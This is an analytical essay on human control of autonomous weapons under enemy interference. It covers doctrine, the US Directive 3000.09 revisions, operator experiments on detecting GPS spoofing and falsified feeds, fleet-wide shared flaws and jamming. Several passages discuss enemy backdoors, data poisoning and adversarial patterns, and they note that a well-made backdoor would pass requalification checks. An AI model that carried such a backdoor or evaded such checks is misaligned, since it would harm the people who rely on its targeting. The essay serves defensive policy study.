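British doctrine bases the case for human control on responsibility. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry's directive for implementing this policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), says that such involvement is how the ministry exercises meaningful human control, "and therefore human responsibility and accountability".

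NATO's 2021 principles, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility". An article on command responsibility on The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes them. It adds that 42 states, not including Australia, called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025.

None of this wording depends on interference. A commander would owe the same duty when fighting an enemy who had no hackers at all.

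Enemy interference makes responsibility harder to assign. If an intruder alters a video feed so that a bus looks like a missile launcher, an operator may follow every rule and still approve a strike on the bus. It would be unfair to blame the operator, who had no way of knowing. The commander who chose the weapon, or the officials who accepted its weak security, might deserve blame, but they would deserve it whether or not an operator approved the strike.

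Responsibility could still help indirectly against deception, because people who expect to answer for a strike have a reason to look closely. Scharre thinks "unwarranted trust" in automation contributed to the Patriot losses, so he calls for training and a culture that stress responsibility.

He also describes a crew exercising this kind of judgement during the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was guiding a bomb towards a suspected Serbian radar, using the infrared sensor in the bomb's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer said he was steering the bomb into an empty field. The crew needed a clear picture and a working radio link to divert the bomb, and an enemy who jammed the link would have stopped them.

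British policy doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The 2024 directive lists no forbidden systems, and the ministry expects nearly any concept could be made to comply. The directive's cover note calls it in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Some weapons will make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike under Britain's 2026 defence investment plan, according to MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire*, a company blog and so a weak source. If so, the ministry can still hold the commander who launches them responsible.

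### One flaw in a thousand copies

Because identical weapons tend to share their flaws, Scharre wants militaries to add up the damage that all the copies in operation could do. People in the same situation, however, tend to make different mistakes, and he considers it "extremely unlikely" that thousands of them would make exactly the same one. His argument depends more on these differences between people than on any one operator's alertness.

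If each weapon in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 has a 1 percent chance of failing in a battle, and the failures are independent, about 10 will fail. The number will be between 4 and 16 about 96 percent of the time, so a commander can plan for it.

If all 1,000 weapons instead run the same model, with a 1 percent chance that it contains a flaw the battle will expose, there is a 99 percent chance that no weapon fails and a 1 percent chance that all of them do. The average is still 10 failures, but the commander now risks losing the whole fleet at once. The commander could also divide the fleet among four models, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a flaw.

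| Fleet of 1,000 weapons | Average failures | Chance that none fail | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10 | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| One model with a possible shared flaw | 10 | 99% | 1% |
| Four models, 250 weapons each | 10 | 96% | 0.000001% |

These figures understate the danger of the shared flaw when there is an enemy, because an enemy who has found it can wait to exploit it until the most important battle, while an accidental fault appears at random. Each new version of the model may also introduce a serious flaw. If a military issues 50 versions, each with a 1 percent chance of such a flaw, it has about a 40 percent chance of fielding at least one flawed version.

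Operators would reduce the losses, though by less than their numbers suggest. If the flaw makes each of 1,000 weapons propose a bad strike, and each weapon's operator independently has a 70 percent chance of refusing, about 300 bad strikes will go ahead. But operators take the same courses and look at the same kind of screen, so some deceptions will fool many of them. Suppose half of all deceptions fool 5 percent of operators and the other half fool 55 percent. Operators still refuse 70 percent of bad strikes on average, but any one attack results in either 50 bad strikes or 550.

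Operators can also warn each other. If the first few who refuse a strike report it quickly, commanders can ground the rest of the fleet. But commanders could also stop a flawed fleet without having a person approve every strike. They could send ten weapons ahead, have people examine the results, and hold back the other 990 until those people are satisfied. This would use up ten weapons and catch many ordinary flaws, but not a backdoor whose trigger the enemy withholds until the whole fleet is in the air. Individual approval has a clearer advantage against that kind of backdoor, provided the flaw causes bad strikes rather than missed targets.

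Using several models also protects against losing everything at once, but it makes partial failures more frequent. With four models, the chance that at least one group fails rises from 1 to about 4 percent. Arif similarly recommends independent channels of data, so that an attack on one doesn't disable the whole system. Using several models helps less if they share training data or if an attack on one also works on the others.

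The threat therefore supports the claim about fleets, but as a reason for using a variety of systems and limiting how many copies operate unchecked. Individual approval is the slowest way to achieve both.

### Red teams and better data

Several military authors respond to the same threat by asking for stronger AI systems rather than less autonomy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, then the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence and cyber, warned on a conference panel about information warfare that if an enemy could introduce uncertainty into any part of the decision process, "we're kind of dead in the water". She asked what the service was doing to defend its algorithms and training data. She also mentioned Major Rena DeHenre, who had proposed a central red team to look for weaknesses in the Pentagon's AI.

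Whitty wants the Pentagon to record every time an enemy could have observed American equipment. Planners could then estimate what an enemy's model had learned and change the equipment's appearance, for example with a different shade of paint. New equipment could stay in shielded hangars, and units could train only when light and cloud cover make them hard to observe. He also proposes that the military regularly requalify its own models, as it does its pilots. Engineers would retrain a model on recent data and compare its scores with earlier ones. A drop might mean that someone had corrupted the data, though a well-made backdoor would still pass this check.

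Jatho and Kroll ask the military to doubt reported performance, to deploy AI only with safeguards, and to test the operator and the machine together. The last request bears most directly on the case for human control, because a test of the machine alone can't show whether adding an operator helps.

British guidance also treats interference mainly as a security problem. *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary of the 2024 directive by the law firm Burges Salmon, says that teams must build in protection against adversarial threats from the start and that suppliers must show where their data came from. *Principles into Practice*, a training tool for British defence staff, lists adversarial attacks and data poisoning among the risks, and encryption, secure coding, rigorous testing and access controls among the safeguards.

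These measures make a successful attack less likely, but they do little to limit the damage if one succeeds. In the example of 1,000 identical weapons, a red team that found half of all serious flaws would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but a flaw it missed would still affect all 1,000.

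## What US Directive 3000.09 requires against spoofing and hacking

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, binds every US service, unlike articles by individual officers. It names most of the attacks those officers fear, but its conclusion differs from theirs. It requires the services to design and test weapons with enemy interference in mind, and it doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

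### A revision due in September 2026

In NSPM-11, a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline for the update was 3 September, but as of 2 December the latest known version was still the one from January 2023.

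The Pentagon could have revised the directive without announcing it. In April it quietly changed its doctrine on choosing targets, and the public learned of this only in June, from a Bloomberg report that NDTV also ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the US may need completely autonomous ones. A revised directive might also move toward more autonomy, but the doctrine doesn't indicate whether the clauses on spoofing would remain.

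The 2023 version can stay in force for up to ten years (Human Rights Watch, 2023), until January 2033, if nothing replaces it.

### Interference as a kind of failure

The directive defines failure as an actual or perceived loss of a weapon's intended function. The causes it lists include cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys, along with ordinary ones such as coding errors. Under this definition, a drone that attacks an inflatable decoy tank has failed, even if every part worked as designed.

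The 2012 definition already included enemy cyber-attacks and supply-chain infiltration, as the Federation of American Scientists reported when the first version came out, so their inclusion was not a late reaction to machine learning. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version, a few years before his paper on the risks of hacked weapons, and later annotated the new version in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023).

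The services must minimise the probability and consequences of failure. Under the glossary's definition of "minimize", they must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but they need not seek the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. The duty therefore covers a pattern that makes a friendly truck look like an enemy tank, but it hardly applies to one that hides a real tank, because the weapon then attacks nothing. Other clauses address that case by requiring weapons to work as expected against an enemy.

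Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of emerging-technology policy, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) that the revision was partly meant to clarify the directive's language. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, though experts told Breaking Defense that it placed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The revision did change several clauses on interference.

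| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy a weapon must cope with | "Adaptive adversaries" | Adaptive adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| The hostile act that security must match | Loss of control to unauthorised parties | Interference by unauthorised parties |
| Limits within which a weapon must finish its attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
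| Attacks on AI | No separate rule | AI must resist "adversarial attacks and spoofing" |
| Lost link on an uncrewed platform | A semi-autonomous weapon must not pick new targets | No separate rule |
| Waiver of the senior review | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, though another clause still requires a legal review |

The change from "loss of control" to interference matters because the new wording includes GPS spoofing, which the old wording arguably missed. Someone who shifts a drone's GPS position 600 metres to the side hasn't taken control of it in the way an intruder with the command codes has.

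The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked against an adaptive enemy. The 2023 version also changed this requirement, so that the measures only have to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapons will work, which is weaker but probably more honest.

### Robust AI without a score

Paragraph 2.9.b(4), the clause on AI, requires each service to use "robust AI" so that a weapon keeps working in real-world settings and under adversarial attacks and spoofing. Testers must verify that the AI is robust "according to design requirements" and that engineers can quickly reprogram the software on new data, which would help if an enemy found a pattern that fools it. The directive also requires repeated cyber tests, and the relevant staff must be able to audit a weapon's data sources, a modest safeguard against poisoning.

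The directive sets no required score for robustness. It doesn't define the term either, but refers readers to the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability." Such thresholds may exist in unpublished Pentagon documents.

Leaving the number out makes sense because one score for every weapon would mean little. The patch experiments showed that an attack's success depends heavily on distance, light and the size of the pattern. The drawback is that a programme largely designs its own tests and can leave out the attacks its detector would fail.

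### Judgment instead of approval

In its best-known phrase, the directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition since 2012. A commander who sets the area, time and type of target before launch might satisfy the requirement, even if nobody sees the target before the weapon strikes.

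Officials sometimes describe a stricter policy than the directive sets out. In June 2026, one told Bloomberg that the department ensures a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV. That may accurately describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it, so the Pentagon could change the practice without amending the directive.

The directive also relies little on operators to catch deception. Their screens must clearly show the weapon's status, and their training must cover how enemy action could affect the weapon's limits. But no clause specifically requires the independent second source an operator needs to notice a false picture or position.

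### Exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon system normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The research under secretary joins them for the first, and the acquisition under secretary for the second.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones, provided they select equipment, not people, as targets. For bases and crewed vehicles, the exemption covers only defense against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for slower responses. Autonomous systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt. All these weapons must still meet the design and testing requirements.

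The 2023 directive added exemptions for weapons that defend drones and for defences located away from the base they protect. In both cases there may be nobody on site to disable the weapon by hand, so its supervisor depends on the communications link.

The glossary may close part of this gap. A supervised weapon must let operators end an attack even in the event of a "weapon system failure", and the definition of failure includes jamming. Together, these definitions seem to require that the weapon be able to stop when the enemy cuts the link, for example by holding fire until contact returns. But this is an inference, and a manufacturer could argue that it designed the weapon to be supervised and the enemy defeated the design.

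The directive does not cover unarmed drones or any system that isn't a weapon. It probably would not cover a language model that summarises intelligence reports, so the clause on adversarial attacks would not protect an officer who relies on those summaries.

In urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review if any of the reviewing officials requests it. Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for keeping this power in 2023. A waiver removes the senior officials' check but leaves the design and testing duties in place. The timing makes a waiver risky, because a new kind of jamming that grounds an army's drones is the sort of emergency that would prompt a request. A weapon rushed out in response would face a capable electronic enemy after less scrutiny than usual.

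### The missing rule on lost communications

One sentence in the 2012 text addressed degraded or failed communications, the situation that divides the two sides of this debate. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that, in that situation, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 text has no such sentence.

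The 2012 text was never a complete ban, so this change is smaller than it looks. It allowed the senior officials to approve weapons outside its standard categories, so a service could have asked permission for a drone that selects new targets on its own after losing its link. The 2023 version also requires approval for such a drone. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system", and a mode that selects new targets after the link drops is an autonomous mode.

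The two versions differ more on accidents. Suppose designers intend a drone to fly home when it loses contact, but a software fault makes it resume its search and attack. The 2012 sentence plainly required them to prevent this. Under the new text, they have only a general duty to keep unintended engagements to an acceptable level, with "communications degradation" as one of the listed causes. A tester could more easily have insisted on a lost-link test under the 2012 wording.

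It is unclear why the sentence was deleted. Horowitz's remark about clarifying the language would fit the removal of a redundant rule, and the Department of Defense said the changes clarified which weapons need senior review, but neither statement explains this deletion.

### A jam-resistant drone in the review

Suppose a company offers the Army a small attack drone that can finish its mission under jamming. In the basic version, the operator picks a tank, and the onboard camera steers the drone to it even if the link to the operator then fails. The drone is semi-autonomous because this is terminal guidance towards a target a person has selected. The acquisition rules require a record of why no senior review is needed, and the Army can then move on to ordinary approval.

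The company also offers a second mode in which, if the link fails before the operator has picked a target, the drone searches a 5-by-5-kilometre square for 20 minutes and attacks any tank of a given model. Tanks of a given model are not a specific target group, so this mode makes the drone an autonomous weapon system. The company can't avoid the review by delivering the drone with the mode switched off and letting a field unit switch it on, because commanders may not use or modify a weapon in this way without specific approval. Calling the first batch a prototype doesn't avoid the review either, because "fielding" includes putting prototypes into operational use.

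Before formal development, the reviewers ask whether the drone will stay within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. Under jamming it can't ask, so it must break off, which requires knowing where it is. If an enemy shifts its computed position by 3 kilometres along one side of the approved square, the drone searches a square that is 60 percent outside the approved area and detects no violation. To pass, the company would need a way to check position without satellites, such as matching the ground to a map. The reviewers also want a preliminary legal review and a test plan that includes possible enemy action.

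To test the drone, the Army might next fly 60 trials with jamming, false GPS signals, decoys and painted trucks. If the drone attacks nothing it shouldn't, and the trials are independent and typical of combat, testers can be 95 percent confident that its rate of wrong attacks is below about 5 percent. A fleet of 1,000 drones, each flying once, could still make nearly 50 wrong attacks. To show a rate below 0.1 percent, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a wrong attack. The directive leaves officials to decide which rate is "acceptable", and the trials provide little evidence about tricks the testers left out.

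Before the military fields the drone, the reviewers check the results, the operators' training and the final legal review. They also check that engineers can correct the software quickly, and that someone will watch for changes in the drone's surroundings, its data and how units use it.

Suppose that six months later the enemy starts painting civilian trucks with a pattern that the model mistakes for a tank, and the company retrains the model. If the expected countermeasures or the algorithms differ substantially from those the officials approved, the new version needs new reviews before development and before fielding. "Substantially" is open to interpretation, and the old approval would probably cover a routine update.

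This trigger applies to modified versions of a weapon. The unmodified drone, which still attacks the painted trucks, is covered by a separate duty to monitor the weapon and decide whether it needs more tests. A service in a hurry could therefore find it easier to keep flying the vulnerable version than to field a heavily revised one. It could reduce this problem by listing a wide range of countermeasures in its first application, but then it would have to show that the drone copes with them.

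### Who checks

Much of this depends on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees tests under realistic conditions and is separate from the services that buy the weapons. The office must set standards for testing autonomous weapons, judge whether tests of those under its oversight have included enemy action, and decide what data to collect after fielding. It approves test plans only for major programmes and others that the Pentagon places under its oversight. A cheap attack drone might fall outside that group. The service buying it would still have to test it, but would judge the tests itself.

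The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. In mid-November the cut was still a proposal, and the department was running on a stopgap law that continues 2026 funding levels until 11 December (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). The cut would not change the duties the directive sets, but the office would probably have to watch fewer programmes or watch them less closely, at a time when the services are buying more autonomous weapons. Spoofing tests would be tempting to cut because they need specialised equipment, open ranges and people who know how an enemy jams.

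The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the review process into law and make the same office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. It would also require ways for operators to intervene and a central record of failures and near misses, which could help analysts recognise when several odd strikes had the same hostile cause. The full Senate had not taken up the bill by 17 November, and the House had passed a different one. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, but both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027.

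The Senate draft would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Pentagon is already building a similar organisation, the Autonomous Warfare Command, and wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed forces. Testers working beside drone crews might learn about new jamming sooner than an office in Washington. But they would answer to a commander whose success depends on getting drones into service, which is a good reason to keep an outside check.

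The Pentagon is even shorter of staff to explain its responsible-AI guidelines. An October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the division responsible had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February and was unlikely to fill the rest, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The auditors also surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, some at an early stage and not all of them weapons. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, which is how the Pentagon is supposed to find out if an enemy has learned to fool the system.

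## Whether human operators notice manipulated data

The case for human control depends on operators noticing manipulated data more often than the machine's own checks do. No public experiment seems to have tested this with soldiers, real weapons and a real enemy. In the closest experiments, researchers played the enemy against drone operators, a yacht's crew and pilots in simulators. The rest of the evidence, including the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the experiments on automation bias, concerns machines that made errors without being attacked.

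### Drone operators with a camera and a map

A team at Duke University ran the most relevant experiment. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea behind it. Spoofing falsifies the drone's position on the operator's map but not the camera's view of the ground. A mismatch between the two, such as a motorway junction on the map and a beach on the camera, is a sign that something is wrong.

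Thirty-six people aged 19 to 34 each supervised simulated drones in two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. They had to keep the drones out of danger zones, count road intersections in the camera picture, and respond to warnings that a drone might be under attack. In a simulated attack, the drone turned at least 30 degrees off its course, and a warning appeared 10 to 20 seconds later. Each participant received 15 warnings over the two sessions, seven of them false.

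The participants recognised 78 percent of the real attacks and dismissed 84 percent of the false warnings. Doubling the number of drones did not significantly change these results, but the drones strayed into danger zones far more often.

That is a good score for people with no dedicated training, but the warnings showed them which drone to check and when. The team deliberately did not test whether operators would notice an attack unprompted after hours of watching uneventful video, which is harder. The simulated attacks were also crude. People can see a change of direction of about 2 degrees, and a careful attacker would pull the drone off course much more slowly than the simulated attacks did.

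The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the one officers make, namely that a person with a genuine camera picture can often confirm or dismiss an alarm that software has already raised. It doesn't show that people do this better than software, because it didn't test any program on the same comparison, although software that matches the ground to a map could make it.

### Crews and their instruments

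People seem to do worse when nothing prompts them to check. In June 2013, Humphreys and his Texas team spoofed the GPS of the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 213-foot yacht, about 30 miles off the Italian coast. The yacht went hundreds of yards off course and no alarm sounded, according to Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course*. UT Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013) adds that the yacht's wake showed a pronounced curve. "The ship actually turned and we could all feel it," Humphreys said, but the crew saw only a straight line on the electronic chart.

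The captain and crew had agreed to the test (Megayacht News, 2013), so they had more reason to be suspicious than most crews. But the test was a demonstration by the people who built the spoofing device. It shows that a crew can miss a diversion but doesn't measure how often crews would.

Spoofing of aircraft has increased sharply in recent years, but published tests of how aircrews respond are scarce. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 30 student pilots flew three short flights in a simulated Cessna. The simulator falsified distance, heading or speed readings without setting off an alarm. The students took an average of 47 seconds to respond, with beginners averaging 52 seconds and the most advanced group 42. All the students seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation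 instrument had failed.

The students spent about 71 percent of the time looking at the group of instruments that included the false readings. Those who looked at it most tended to take longer to notice the problem, though the correlation was weak.

The 47-second figure is only a rough guide to spoofing. The simulator couldn't falsify the moving map, so the map still showed the true position. But the students had no air traffic controller to ask and none of the backup systems that might have raised an alarm. Two of the three flights also included false airspeed readings, which a GPS spoofer couldn't have caused because aircraft measure airspeed from air pressure.

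More experienced pilots have trouble too. In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) had 21 pilots fly an approach to Munich in a simulator. For ten of them, the team manipulated a radio beacon so that the cockpit needle swung round eight nautical miles too early, as if the aircraft had already passed over it. Pilots were supposed to carry on and turn 3.8 miles before the beacon, and those who turned sooner failed. Each pilot flew the approach twice, and on one flight a controller warned that the aircraft might be under cyberattack, whether or not it was.

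| | Pilots who failed with a warning | Pilots who failed without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated beacon | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Normal beacon | 3 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

The warning may have helped the pilots under attack, but it may also have caused errors among pilots whose instruments were working. The groups were too small for either difference to be statistically significant. The overall failure rate under attack means little, because the team set the difficulty so that about half the pilots would fail. Inexperience doesn't explain the failures, because the pilots under attack had flown about 6,000 hours on average, and the others fewer than 1,000.

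The French ecology ministry's *Détermination du Besoin de Formation à la Cybersécurité pour les Pilotes* (2023) describes a test with a more encouraging result, run by French and Israeli authorities and the airline ASL. Eight two-pilot crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Lyon to Bergamo, believing it was an ordinary training session. They faced five simulated attacks, including a false message about the aircraft's weight, fuel readings that rose gradually, and a GPS position that drifted by about 100 metres a minute.

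None of the eight crews realised that it was facing a series of attacks, though one mentioned cybersecurity once. All of them still flew safely. The GPS drift was too slow for a crew to spot, but it eventually triggered an alarm. Every crew then followed the standard procedure, so it didn't matter that they had the wrong idea of the cause. The crews did clearly worse at identifying and handling the problem with the fuel gauges, which set off no alarm and weren't covered by any checklist.

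So a crew can survive an attack without recognising it if something raises an alarm and the crew has a safe routine to fall back on. For a weapon, the routine could be to hold fire whenever two position sources give different readings. In the simulator, though, software detected the drift, not the crew. A wrong diagnosis would also do more harm in war than on a cargo flight, because an operator who mistook spoofing for a broken receiver would report it for repair instead of warning every other unit in the area.

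### The picture and the machine's conclusion

The Duke participants saw a live picture of the ground, while the yacht's crew watched a position that a computer had calculated and drawn on a chart. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two results, and it matters for weapons because many operators see only a computer's processed output.

In 2003, Patriot crews saw their computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. When the computer classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile, the crew saw the symbol for a missile. They couldn't look at the aircraft itself, and they had little time to work out from its track that the symbol was wrong.

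The two shootdowns made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements in the main combat phase of the war, according to a U.S. Army Research Laboratory report. The rate alarmed the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre, who asked for a separate review of human performance. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published Scharre's paper, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. No enemy interfered with the system, but if one had deliberately caused the same misclassification, the crew would have seen the same symbol and had the same few seconds to respond.

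The F-15E crew who steered a bomb away from a church in 1999 had a picture of the target. If they had seen only a symbol for a radar site, they would have had no reason to divert the bomb.

Seeing the raw video helps only if no intruder has altered it. Fake satellite pictures pose the same problem. There seems to be no published test of whether military analysts notice them under working conditions. The Duke results don't apply here, because those participants could compare a false position with a true picture. An analyst with a forged picture needs something else to compare it with, such as a picture from another company's satellite or a report from someone on the ground.

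People also differ in how readily they accept a machine's conclusion. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias. Those with the least experience slightly distrusted the machine, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators trust a targeting system more than they should.

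The participants were members of the public, and soldiers may behave differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The military group understood more accurately what AI could do and was less prone to the bias, which weakens the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the screen shows.

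Both experiments concern mistakes the AI makes on its own, not mistakes an enemy causes. Ordinary mistakes tend to cluster in hard cases, such as poor light or unusual vehicles, where an experienced operator learns to be careful, but an enemy can choose a case that looks easy and that the machine has always got right. *What is Human in Judgment?* also points out that senior staff can impose a flawed system on people who would have doubted it.

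### Why most suspicions would be wrong

When attacks are rare, most of an operator's alarms can be false even if the operator catches most of the attacks. Suppose an enemy has manipulated one video feed in every 1,000, and an operator catches 80 percent of the manipulated feeds but wrongly suspects 5 percent of the genuine ones. Among 100,000 feeds, the operator would catch 80 of the 100 manipulated ones and wrongly suspect 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine ones. Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms, or about 1.6 percent, would be correct.

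In general, if m is the share of feeds that the enemy has manipulated, c the share of those that the operator catches, and f the share of genuine feeds that the operator wrongly suspects, then

chance that an alarm is right = m·c / (m·c + (1 − m)·f)

The same operator looks far more reliable where attacks are common.

| Share of feeds manipulated | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
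| 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% |
| 1 in 2 | 94% |

The Duke experiment was close to the last row, since just over half the warnings were real. When participants decided that a drone was under attack, they were right about 85 percent of the time. With the same skill but only one attack per 1,000 feeds, such judgments would be right about 0.5 percent of the time. Experimenters need many attacks to get usable numbers, but this makes participants look more reliable than operators would be where attacks are rare.

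An operator whose suspicions prove wrong 98 times out of 100 will learn to ignore them, or a commander will order the operator to stop holding up strikes. An enemy can exploit this by leaving the data feeds alone for months and then manipulating many of them on the day of an offensive, when operators have good reason from experience to think that an odd picture is a glitch.

An alarm that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. In the example, the operator's suspicion raises the probability of manipulated data sixteenfold, from 0.1 to 1.6 percent. If a second look takes twenty seconds and a mistake would kill friendly troops, the second look is worthwhile, but a 1.6 percent chance of manipulation would be a poor reason to call off an urgent strike.

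Further checks improve the odds that a suspected feed is really manipulated, provided their errors are independent of the first operator's. If a second operator, as accurate as the Duke participants, reviews every feed the first one suspected, the chance that a feed they both suspect is really manipulated rises to about 7 percent. A third, equally accurate check raises it to about 28 percent. But each check also dismisses some real attacks. The first operator catches 80 percent of the manipulated feeds, and fewer than half are still under suspicion after the third check. If all three people look at the same falsified screen, the extra checks may add almost nothing.

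### What improves an operator's chances

Having an independent source to check against seems to help most. The crews flying to Bergamo compared their instruments and asked air traffic control about anything that didn't fit, which kept them out of trouble even though they didn't understand what was happening. A drone operator may have only the camera picture and a map, so it matters what is visible on the ground. In 641 checks at Duke, participants who compared road patterns made errors 15 percent of the time, compared with 19 to 20 percent for those who relied on terrain or landmarks. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, identified two main strategies among the participants but found no significant difference in accuracy between them. Either strategy would leave an operator with little to compare over open sea, desert or snow.

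Elfar and colleagues used these results to design a route planner. It treats the flight as a game against an attacker who can bend each leg of the route slightly, for example by turning a northward leg to the north-east. The drone's true position is unknown until an operator correctly judges whether the camera picture matches the map. The planner therefore routes the drone over distinctive ground and schedules the checks, while limiting the operator's workload. To predict where checks would succeed, the team had people rate how similar 100 pairs of places looked, and trained a model on the ratings.

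With scheduled checks, operators no longer have to become suspicious unprompted, which partly solves a problem the Duke experiment avoided. The checks still depend on genuine video, and an enemy who can falsify both the video and the reported position could make them match.

How much extra time would help is less clear. At Duke, participants who took longer over a warning were right less often, probably because the difficult cases took longer, so the result doesn't show that faster decisions are more accurate. The average student pilot took 47 seconds to react, which suggests a lower limit for people who aren't expecting trouble. An operator with 30 seconds to approve a strike would have to decide in less time than that. A unit could gain time by checking the drone's position on the way to the target area, when nobody is waiting for a decision.

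Training has had mixed results. In the French and Israeli test, half the crews read a computer-based briefing on cyber threats just before the flight, but the team found no clear difference between them and the other crews. The simulator session seems to have worked better. Two-thirds of those who answered a later survey said they were more aware of what a cyberattack could do to a flight, though this doesn't show that their skills improved. More experienced student pilots reacted faster, but Durieux and colleagues found students at every level equally inclined to look for evidence that their first guess was right. That second finding is tentative because it rests on a single observer's judgment.

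More awareness could also produce more false alarms. The French ecology ministry report warns that trained crews might blame a cyberattack for an ambiguous fault with an ordinary cause. In the video feed example, suppose a more suspicious operator wrongly doubted 10 percent of genuine feeds instead of 5 percent. Even if the operator caught every manipulated feed, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be right.

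Knowledge of the threat is more useful when it is specific. If intelligence shows that the enemy is spoofing GPS in one valley, and one feed in ten from there is false, the same operator's alarm is right 64 percent of the time instead of 1.6 percent. With a warning like that, the operator also knows which reading to distrust and which to check it against. The pilots approaching Munich heard only that an attack "might have compromised your systems", so they had reason to doubt every instrument but couldn't tell which ones to trust.

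## Jamming as a reason for more autonomy

An operator can refuse a bad strike only while the radio link works, and near the front in Ukraine it often doesn't. *The Autonomous Battlefield and Why the U.S. Military Isn’t Ready for It*, ThreatBeat's repost of an essay by retired US general David Petraeus and a co-author, concludes that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (June 2026) calls the link to the operator the critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share.

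Both are right about the weakness, but that doesn't mean machines must choose the targets. Most of the measures Ukraine and Russia have taken against jamming leave that choice to a person.

### Why the link fails near a jammer

A drone's antenna picks up the operator's signal and the jammer's noise together, so the link depends on which arrives stronger. Over a clear path, the power of each falls with the square of the distance. The ratio of jamming power J to signal power S at the drone is

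J/S = (PjGj / PtGt) × (Rt / Rj)²

Pj and Pt are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the controller. Gj and Gt are the gains of their antennas, which measure how strongly each antenna concentrates its power towards the drone. Rj and Rt are their distances from the drone.

Suppose a 10-watt jammer is 1 km from a drone, the drone's 1-watt controller is 10 km away, and the antenna gains are equal. The jammer has ten times the power, and its shorter distance gives it another factor of 100, so its noise reaches the drone 1,000 times stronger than the controller's signal. To match it, the operator would need a 1,000-watt transmitter, which is easy for an enemy to locate, or would have to come within about 320 metres of the drone.

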